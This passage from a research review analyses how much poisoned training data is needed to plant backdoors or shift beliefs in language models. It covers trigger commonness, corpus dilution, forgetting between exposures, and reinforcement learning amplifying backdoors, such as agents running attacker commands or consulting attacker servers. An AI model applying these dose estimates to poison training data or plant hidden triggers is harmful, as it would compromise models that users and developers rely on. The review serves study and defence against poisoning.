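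Dilution also applies to narrow questions. In a corpus 20 times larger, each question would have 2,000 clean documents, and the attacker's 250 would fall from 71% of the documents on that question to 11%. The attacker's share would stay the same only if the extra text was about other things, which may be realistic for obscure details but is less likely for questions that people keep writing about.

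The best-known version of the sparsity argument comes from work on image generators. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) aimed to show that artists could deter companies from using their work without permission by altering the images they post. They argued that only the training images related to a given concept matter, although many people thought the approach hopeless because training sets held hundreds of millions of images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total, and "dog" appeared with about 0.1%.

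These shares are small, but 0.1% of 600 million is 600,000 images, far more than the "thousands" per concept in the paper's introduction. The figures also depend on what counts as related. "Portrait" appeared with 0.17% of the images, but including words of similar meaning raised the share to 3.28%, or nearly 20 million images.

The team then trained an image generator from scratch on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each target concept. When they added 500 images with the wrong captions, the generator drew the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an image classifier. Existing generators, which had already learned from an average of 986,000 related images per concept, drew the wrong thing 85% of the time after training on 750 images with the wrong captions. This looks like strong evidence that the number of poisoned images needed for a common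 subject is nearly constant, since over 400 times as much clean data raised it only slightly.

However, the existing generators received the poison during a later update on 100,000 randomly chosen images. If those had the same mix as the original data, only about 160 would have been related to each concept, fewer than the poisoned images. Souly and colleagues saw the same with language models when the poison came last. The result is weak evidence about poison mixed into the original training data.

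Shan and colleagues ran a more direct test on the generator trained from scratch. They added clean images related to the target concept and measured how many poisoned images their optimised attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time. That number rose linearly with the number of clean images and averaged 2% of it. Under the counting model, reaching 90% would take nine poisoned images for every clean one, about 450 times as many as the attack needed. The researchers' explanation is that clean images vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the poisoned images were designed to push the weights in the same direction.

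The attack therefore needed few poisoned examples, but the number still grew in proportion to the competing data. If text behaved the same way, which is a big assumption, 500,000 clean examples would require 10,000 poisoned ones, and 10 million would require 200,000.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) later borrowed the sparsity idea for an attack that makes image generators insert a logo. The attack needs no trigger, but it works more efficiently when the poisoned images are paired with phrases that are rare in training captions and common in users' requests, because fewer clean images then interfere. Evidently, people can ask about a subject often even when little clean data protects it.

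Models don't keep contexts fully separate, though. In *Nightshade*, the amount of data on a concept and closely related concepts predicted vulnerability better than the frequency of the word alone. The poison also spread to related concepts. With 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the target concept, 76% on the most closely related concepts and 22% on more distant ones. For unrelated concepts, the success rate was 5%, no higher than a clean model's ordinary error rate.

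Language models can apply new text even further from its original context. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from a text that joy was associated with the colour vermilion. The model then gave "vermilion" as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers it had previously given with high confidence. This spillover was strongest for words to which the model had assigned a low probability before training, particularly below one in a thousand. A planted claim might therefore affect questions that the attacker never wrote about, especially if its wording is surprising. Clean text may spill over in the same way and help protect related questions that have little text of their own, which makes it hard to say how many clean documents counteract a poisoned one.

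## How does the amount of text on a subject affect what a model learns?

The counting model doesn't account for forgetting or for the repetition that learning requires. Researchers have measured both effects in training with no attacker, and a model has to learn a planted claim in the same way.

### How many documents does a fact need?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) matched quiz questions to the training documents that might have taught a model the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

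Two checks suggest that models do worse on rare facts because they see fewer documents about them, not because the facts are harder. People who could consult the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The team also deleted every document that matched a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially on the questions that originally had many matching documents.

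For facts with fewer than five matching documents, the number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, didn't predict accuracy, so a subject's fame apparently did little to help the model learn rare facts about it. The counts are rough, since a third of the 300 matched documents the team read contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using copies of the model saved during training. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose over the next 1.5 trillion. Across all the languages, the probability of recalling a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's document count, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

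They also looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. It was 108 for English and ranged from 12 (Spanish) to 3,485 (Arabic) for other languages, so there is no sign of a universal threshold. The English cut-off is close to the 250 documents used in the poisoning experiments, but it classified facts only slightly better than guessing that the model knew all of them (82% correct, compared with about 80%).

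In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling each mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference to rarer facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also reports that failures on rare knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average.

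Models also forgot common facts they had learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that, between tests, it both learned and forgot more of the common facts than of the rarer ones. It forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared over 1,000 times. Some of this is to be expected, because the model had learned more of the common facts and so had more of them to forget.

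The same team tried to override facts by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asking for the capital. This worked best when the training text only weakly linked the subject with the true answer. The result suggests that well-covered facts are harder to displace, although a prompt, unlike poisoning, doesn't change a model's weights.

### How a fact fades between exposures

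In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each appearance immediately raised the probability the model assigned to the facts in the passage, and the gain then faded until the next appearance. A model therefore learns a fact when these small gains build up faster than they fade.

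If *R* is the share of the gain that remains, then between *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> steps after the last exposure

change in *R* ≈ −*a* × log<sub>10</sub>(*t*<sub>2</sub>/*t*<sub>1</sub>).

For repeated passages in the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* was about 0.25 midway through pretraining, so the model lost about a quarter of the gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure. If this trend continued, the gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model will never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than some such interval, however long training continues.

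This would make the frequency of the documents matter as well as their number, because the same 250 documents are ten times further apart in a corpus ten times larger.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. The amount of earlier training made no clear difference: copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained similar amounts. This agrees with the Pythia experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which later copies learned the backdoor about as quickly as earlier ones. Clean text before the poison seems to offer little protection, so any dilution probably comes from clean text between or after the poisoned documents.

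### When a small share teaches nothing

A fact can also appear too rarely for a model to learn it at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created 320,000 artificial biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models on 32 billion tokens.

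A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and it improved steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies to learn, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and jumped to 80% at 40%. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the share fixed and enlarged the model.

With a 20% share, the smaller model's recall remained near zero even after the team extended its training to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

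Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training tends to use the space where it reduces the total loss most. Storing a biography is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss more than using the same space for other web text. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in that text, so it has less to lose by storing a rarer fact. In their theory, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is

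*f*<sub>min</sub> ∝ 1 / *M*<sup>*α*+1</sup>,

where *M* is the model's capacity and *α* describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15.

The theory also implies that throwing away some of the data can help. When the team discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest twice as often, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

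Shares of 30% cover hundreds of thousands of people. At the smaller model's threshold, a single biography made up about 0.00009% of the training text. The 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus made up a larger share, 0.00016%, and they all taught one behaviour to a model nearly 200 times the size. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that attack to fail.

### The Hubble models

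In the experiments with 72 models, adding clean text did little to weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents. However, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that training on more text weakens a model's memory of a fixed number of inserted texts.

Researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into both corpora, choosing at random how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. On nearly all tests, repetition improved the 8-billion-parameter model's memory of the inserted text more slowly when the model was trained on the larger corpus.

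The team had removed clean documents that matched the inserted texts, and many details in the biographies were random, so little clean text contradicted them. In the counting model, the on-topic share would be close to 100% in both corpora, so the extra text should have made no difference. The Hubble result therefore conflicts with a constant count even for rare content.

Repetition still had a strong effect. In the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the larger model to identify a missing personal detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied most of the text. In the larger corpus, the researchers tested how well the model's loss distinguished inserted biographies from ones they had left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.54 for one copy, 0.65 for four, 0.90 for 16 and 1 for 64 or more.

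### Can dilution and a constant count both be right?

The best-supported explanation is that larger models learn more from each copy, which offsets the dilution. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into training data and measured how much better models then did on them than on similar questions left out. When they enlarged the model and the corpus together, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, they found these advantages in percentage points:

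| Model size | Training tokens (approximate) | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 6 | 15 | 54 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11 | 25 | 51 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 16 | 32 | 47 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 16 | 30 | 43 |

The corpus grew about thirteenfold, yet the effect of 4 or 12 copies at least roughly doubled. The smaller effect of 144 copies in larger models doesn't indicate dilution, because all four models got about 96% of the questions with 144 copies right, while larger models did better on the questions left out.

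When the model stayed at 124 million parameters, however, 12 copies gave an 18-point advantage with twice the usual amount of text and no detectable advantage with 15 times the usual amount.

The capacity theory fits this pattern. If a model becomes ten times larger, the minimum frequency at which it learns something falls by a factor of 14 with the measured exponent, or 19 with the predicted one. If the corpus also becomes ten times larger, the frequency of a fixed number of documents falls only tenfold, so the documents should still be enough. If only the corpus grows, the number of documents needed should rise in proportion.

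This can explain the main result of Souly and colleagues, but not why dilution was weak in their models of fixed size. The narrow range of corpus sizes alone doesn't explain it either. Souly and colleagues tested 0.5 to 2 times the usual amount of text. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models had an overlapping range, about 0.7 to 3.7 times the usual amount, and already showed dilution.

The number of repetitions explains part of the difference. Once a model has seen a text often enough to score perfectly on a test, as Hubble's did with 64 copies, the test can hardly show dilution. But Souly and colleagues saw little dilution even while the model was still learning the backdoor, long before it reached any maximum score. A small model also failed to learn the biographies after 3,000 exposures, so hundreds of repetitions aren't always enough.

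Forgetting between exposures might explain more, and there is good evidence that it happens. Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model retained nothing from texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter. Bordt and colleagues found that even 144 repetitions could leave no advantage after enough further training. In OLMo-7B, inserting benchmark questions four times raised accuracy by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps.

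Whether forgetting reconciles the two sets of results is conjecture, but a rough calculation is possible. With the rate that Chang and colleagues measured, the share of a gain left after a gap of *g* tokens is about 0.25 × (11 − log<sub>10</sub> *g*). If the copies are evenly spaced:

| Inserted text | Average gap in tokens | Gain left at the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents in 12 billion tokens | 48 million | 83% |
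| 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens | 1 billion | 50% |
| 256 Hubble copies in 100 billion tokens | 400 million | 60% |
| 256 Hubble copies in 500 billion tokens | 2 billion | 43% |
| 4 Hubble copies in 100 billion tokens | 25 billion | 15% |
| 4 Hubble copies in 500 billion tokens | 125 billion | none |

By this estimate, the poisoned documents were close enough together for their effects to build up, but the four copies in Hubble's larger corpus were too far apart. For the 600-million-parameter model, increasing the amount of text from half to double the usual amount would lower the share of the effect left from about 90% to 75%, a drop that three training runs per setting might not reveal. Souly and colleagues' mixing experiments with Pythia were even less likely to detect forgetting, because the poisoned batches were never more than five steps apart.

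These percentages are only illustrative. Chang and colleagues followed the passages for about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, so the percentages for longer gaps are extrapolations. Forgetting was also much faster with smaller batches. A backdoor may fade at a different speed from a fact.

Finally, a backdoor may be easier to learn than a biography. All 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule, whereas a biography contains details that apply to one person. The rule also helps the model predict hundreds of tokens in each poisoned document, so under the capacity theory it would be more useful to store than a birth date. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised some kinds of personal detail better than others from the same text, but this is only weak support because they didn't test backdoors. A proper test would insert a backdoor and a set of biographies into the same two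 corpora, with equal numbers of copies.

If this explanation is right, the effectiveness of an attack on a common subject would depend on its form. Hundreds of documents that all express the same dislike of a politician might teach the model a single rule, while hundreds of separate false claims would each have to be repeated for the model to learn them.

Model size helps an attacker less when developers train the model on far more text than usual. Bordt and colleagues note that Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the usual amount. In a corpus of that size, 250 poisoned documents would be about 60 billion tokens apart. By the same rough calculation, only about 6% of what the model gained from one document would remain when the next appeared. Clean text about a famous politician would appear far more often, so its effects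 would have much less time to fade.

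## Do backdoors triggered by ordinary words need more data?

A trigger made of ordinary words is closer to a common subject than a rare string is. In the largest experiment so far, Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger in pretraining, and the ordinary one worked about nine times as often in their largest model. This seems to contradict the counting model, under which an attacker should need more poison the more common the trigger's words are, because clean text already contains those words, usually with nothing unusual after them.

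### An agent with two kinds of trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models used the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the text. The team's counts for lower rates imply that this was about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each.

They then trained each model to act as an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands on a computer. This later training used no poisoned data. It consisted of about 144,000 example answers, 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts) on 200 command-line tasks.

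The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was any file path of a kind found on one company's machines. These are the results after all the training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Model size | Rare trigger, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, per attempt | Ordinary trigger, per attempt |
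|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.4% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 1.8% | 50.9% |

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, though results varied a lot between runs. The 92.7% is only partly due to the number of tries, since about half of single attempts succeeded. The rare trigger's 10.5% depends much more on the number of tries.

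The table covers poisoned documents that state the rule in prose. Documents that show the behaviour in example conversations were far less effective. In the largest model, they produced 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stated rule as knowledge, which clean training in tool use doesn't correct, but learns example conversations as a pattern of response, which clean conversations easily overwrite. They didn't test this explanation separately.

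Clean post-training did little to remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preference pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85% across the three base models, probably because they hadn't yet learned the format of agent requests. Testing only the base model could therefore have missed a backdoor that later worked about nine times out of ten.

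After the first stage of post-training, the models also responded to paths that appeared in no poisoned document almost as often as to those they had seen (92.0% and 92.2%), so they had learned a general pattern instead of a list of strings.

### Was the ordinary trigger actually common?

Probably not. The company's name may be common on the web, but file paths containing it are presumably rare, though the paper doesn't report how many were in the training text. Even if 5,000 clean documents had contained one, the 500,000 poisoned documents would have made up 99% of all documents with the trigger. In the counting model, both triggers would then face almost equally little competition from clean documents.

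Some of the gap between the triggers may come from the test requests, which also differed. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, and the planted command resembled ones that people use for that purpose. The rare trigger came with unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs. The team had removed requests to download or install things from that set, because these might have set off the behaviour by themselves. Putting the rare trigger at a random place in the request, instead of in an attached note, made little difference (12.5% against 10.5%), but this test used the same unrelated tasks.

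Models trained without poison never produced the planted command, so the setup requests alone can't explain the result. The poisoned models also never produced it on 300 general command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. But Hu and colleagues report no test of the same setup requests with another company's path, so it is hard to tell how much the 92.7% depends on the trigger and how much on the poisoned models having learned to produce the command for setup requests in general.

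The experiment shows that relying on victims to supply the trigger needn't weaken the attack, but it provides little evidence about whether common words make good triggers.

### Fewer documents

The team also ran smaller doses, with one training run for each combination. A dash means that they didn't run it. The figures are again the percentage of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts, after post-training:

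| Trigger | Model size and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 600 million, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| Rare | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | – | 20.8% | – |
| Rare | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary | 600 million, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
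| Ordinary | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 0.0% | – | – | – |

All five runs with 250 documents failed. These documents were much shorter than the ones Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them came to about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens for 250 of theirs. With 2,500 documents, the amount of text was similar to theirs, but the agent backdoor was still barely detectable. Either the harder behaviour or the clean post-training could explain why it did much worse than the gibberish backdoor.

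The small percentages deserve caution. The 1.4% in the largest model is about 14 requests out of 1,000, and only 0.07% of single attempts. The effect is probably real, since the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. But 20 times as many documents gave a lower figure, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs.

The 20.8% is odd too. The three models of the same size in the main experiment were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, at a higher poison rate, yet they averaged 4.0% and the highest reached 9.4%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate explains the difference. Single runs can't establish a threshold when results are this erratic.

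According to the paper's abstract, the 4-billion-parameter model reaches roughly 92% at a 0.1% poison rate and stays above zero at 0.0005%. The first result is for the ordinary trigger and the second is for the rare one. The ordinary trigger wasn't tested between 2,500 and about 500,000 documents, and 2,500 had no effect in the two smaller models. The number of documents the ordinary trigger needs could be anywhere in that 200-fold range, so the experiment can't show which trigger needs more data.

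### When the trigger word really is common

Researchers have tested commonness more directly in smaller systems. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, fine-tuned a text classifier on film reviews, using single words of different frequencies as triggers for a positive verdict. They measured the smallest poison rate that gave an attack success rate above 90%. It rose almost linearly with the word's frequency, and they drew a line beneath the results as a lower bound:

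poison rate needed ≥ 0.092 × ρ + 0.15,

where ρ is the percentage of reviews that contain the word and the poison rate is also in percent. In their training set of 42,500 reviews, a word found in 1% of reviews would need at least 100 poisoned ones, and a word found in 20% would need about 850.

The line has a fixed part, equivalent to about 64 reviews, and a part that adds roughly nine poisoned reviews for every 100 clean reviews containing the word. This looks like the combination suggested earlier, a minimum amount plus an amount proportional to the competing text. However, the team didn't vary the size of the training set, so the fixed part could be a set number of reviews or a set share of the training data.

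Nine per 100 is also far below the nine-to-one ratio needed for 90% success under the counting model. This is probably because a typical common word appears in both good and bad clean reviews, so the poison only has to outweigh weak evidence about the verdict. A word that consistently appears with one verdict in clean text should be harder to use as a trigger.

Other classifier studies also found that rarer trigger words work better, but they differ on how much. *BadNL* (2020) found only a slight advantage for rarer words, because nearly all its triggers worked almost perfectly. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four words of similar meaning at a fixed poison rate of 5%, and the rarer ones succeeded notably more often.

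Backdoors triggered by common words were also harder to plant in an image-search model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned the model so that a common word in a query would bring up the attacker's picture. The picture always appeared in the top ten results when they altered every training example containing the word. It appeared 83% of the time when they altered only some of those examples, and 65% when they left the clean examples alone and added poisoned copies of others. Altering only some examples also means less poison, so competition from clean examples may not explain the whole decline. How the poisoned examples were made mattered even more. Those with loosely generated text succeeded only 4% of the time when the clean examples were again left alone.

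The closest pretraining experiment used DNA instead of language. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two models to continue DNA sequences and planted three triggers in each. In the model that reads DNA in blocks of six letters, two triggers worked more than 95% of the time once poison reached about 1% of the training data, while the third never worked, even at 2%.

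The failed trigger ended in the third most frequent of the 4,096 possible blocks. The team compared the number of poisoned exposures with the number of natural appearances of each trigger's last block:

| Trigger | Poisoned exposures per 1,000 natural appearances of the last block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common last block | 0.87 | Never worked |
| Binding site | 4.46 | Worked |
| Sequence absent from all genomes in the corpus | 3.94 | Worked |

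The failed trigger appeared during training about 27,000 times in poisoned text and 31 million times in natural text. The researchers liken it to choosing "the" as a trigger in English.

The complete trigger appeared only in poisoned examples, because the researchers had removed its exact pair of blocks from the clean data. A predictor that treated the pair as one context would have learned the backdoor easily. But when the researchers replaced each block in turn, the last one affected the model's predictions 2.8 times as much as the one before it. The model relied mainly on this last block, which was common in the clean data, so clean examples outweighed the poisoned ones.

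The other model, which reads one letter at a time, learned the same trigger and responded to it more than 90% of the time. Whether a trigger counts as common can therefore depend on how a model divides its input.

This is still one failure among six combinations, and the models are small (100 million and 800 million parameters). Rarity also doesn't fully explain how much poison a trigger needs, since the sequence that was absent from the corpus needed more than any other successful trigger in both models.

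### Ordinary words in rare combinations

An attacker can make a trigger by combining ordinary words instead of using a single common one. If two words each appear in 1% of clean documents, independently of each other, only one in 10,000 contains both.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested single words and combinations of words as triggers in agents that use software tools. Single-word triggers set off the backdoor by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general requests, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. The backdoor worked on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger in every case, and it worked more often when the trigger had more words.

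*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that longer triggers worked better, in models that summarise computer code. The researchers tried 96 different words in one position of an otherwise fixed trigger, with ten poisoned examples among 10,000. Rarer words worked better, but the correlations between frequency and success were modest, from −0.11 to −0.40 in the three models. The choice of word may have made so little difference because the rest of the trigger was distinctive. Adding words had a larger effect. With five poisoned examples, triggers with one to five added words succeeded 2.4% of the time in one model, and those with six to ten succeeded 29.6% of the time.

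A trigger's length may also matter more than its rarity for keeping a backdoor inactive when the trigger is absent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) compared nine trigger phrases in Qwen3-8B. They poisoned the model during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example answers, and compared the phrases before reinforcement learning. All nine phrases were common in post-training data but rare in samples of the kind of text used for pretraining.

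Long trigger phrases that read like instructions worked 94% to 95% of the time, and models trained on them showed the behaviour in 0% to 18% of prompts without the trigger. With short medical phrases, that figure rose to 28% to 29%, close to the 32% for a model poisoned to show the behaviour everywhere. Rarity can't explain the difference, because the medical phrases were rare in the pretraining samples while some parts of the long phrases were more common. But the long and short phrases also differed in subject and style, and the researchers leave the cause open. The comparison measures how selective a backdoor is, not how much poisoned data it needs.

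Triggers built from real words can also work in models closer to commercial scale. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released open French and English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two harmless backdoors that switch the model from English to French or German, each triggered by a short sequence of Latin words. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned examples, each appearing once. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 98% to 99% of the time in the larger two.

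The smallest model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual ratio, which should favour dilution. But its poisoned examples were only about 120 million tokens apart, closer together than the 250 poisoned documents in the training data for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. By the rough forgetting calculation used earlier, over 70% of one example's effect would remain when the next appeared.

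Gaperon doesn't show how few examples would have been enough, because the team tried only one amount of poisoned data. It is mainly useful as a testbed, since anyone can download the models and study how to find or remove a backdoor whose trigger is known. The team also planted 130 invented facts for later research. Neither experiment covers a common subject, because the trigger word sequences are rare and the facts are fictional.

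### When later training helps the backdoor

Common trigger words can even help a backdoor survive distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an existing one. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors passed to the new model more readily when their trigger words were frequent in the data used for distillation. If a trigger never appears in that data, the new model has fewer chances to learn the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

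Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that almost never activates beforehand. Lai and colleagues planted a tendency to consult an outside server that the attacker controlled. The server returned correct answers, so consulting it earned a higher reward, and clean reinforcement learning made the model do it more often. With 30 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B's use of the server rose from about 1% to 30% of unfamiliar prompts containing the trigger, and stayed at zero without it. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, nine examples were enough to raise the rate from almost zero to 73%, though the model also consulted the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger.

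The trigger had to appear often enough in the reinforcement-learning data for the reward to have an effect. The agents in the pretraining experiment showed no such growth, presumably because their planted command earned no reward. A number of poisoned documents that seems too small after one stage of training may therefore be enough after the next, but only if the later training happens to reinforce the planted behaviour.

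The same study compared a backdoor with and without a trigger. Qwen3-8B learned the triggered behaviour from 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while the untriggered version needed about 3,000, roughly 70 times as many, to reach a similar level. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because few clean prompts contain the trigger, whereas the untriggered version has to overcome the model's strong habit of answering directly on every prompt. If so, even a trigger made of familiar words lets an attacker avoid most of the competition from that habit.

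## How much pretraining text shifts a model's view of a well-known company or fact?

Some untriggered attacks don't have to overcome a strong existing tendency. For example, a clean model may have hardly any preference between Boeing and Airbus, in which case relatively little text might create one.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to try this in pretraining. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that can be compared on a fact, such as Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. They chose at random which product to promote, but for the factual pairs they always promoted the wrong answer, for example that Europe is larger than Africa. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one answer favoring each side. The team put 40 of each pair's questions into the training data as simulated chats with the attacker's answers, and kept the other 10 for testing.

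The poisoned models gave higher probabilities to the attacker's answers about both products and facts, even after clean post-training. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, also produced false claims in free text. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, it answered no and made up areas for both states.

The poison totaled 100 million tokens. Each model had seven poisoned versions, six of them with backdoors, so the seventh apparently covered all 100 pairs. If the pairs had equal shares, each got about a million tokens. The team tested lower poison rates only with the gibberish backdoor, so the results don't show how little text would be enough to change a preference.

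### Three pairs of famous companies

Graf and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned text. They reused three of the earlier pairs, promoting Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and wrote 60 questions with answers by hand for each pair. A typical answer states the preference and gives a reason, such as better suspension or a larger service network. They used 40 as poison and held out 20 for testing, so the test questions were new to the model but similar in style and about the same companies.

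The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison rate was 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, and each model's poison covered only one pair of companies. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

They reported their results by poison rate, but the number of poisoned tokens follows from the design:

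poisoned tokens = 40 × parameters × poison rate.

The first column below is calculated by applying this formula to the published results, and the rows are sorted from the least poison to the most. The last two columns give the change in the preference score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size and averaged over the three pairs.

| Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Model size | Poison rate | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
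|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
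| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the shift rises fairly steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, regardless of model size. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although its corpus was 11 times larger and its poison rate ten times lower. If the shift depended on the poison rate, the larger model should have moved by only about 3 points, as the smallest did at a rate of 0.001%. The next pair of models with similar token counts also shifted by similar amounts,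 18.6 points at 2.6 million tokens and 17.6 at 2.8 million.

Up to about 2.6 million tokens, each tenfold increase in poison added roughly 8 points. Beyond that, more poison made little difference.

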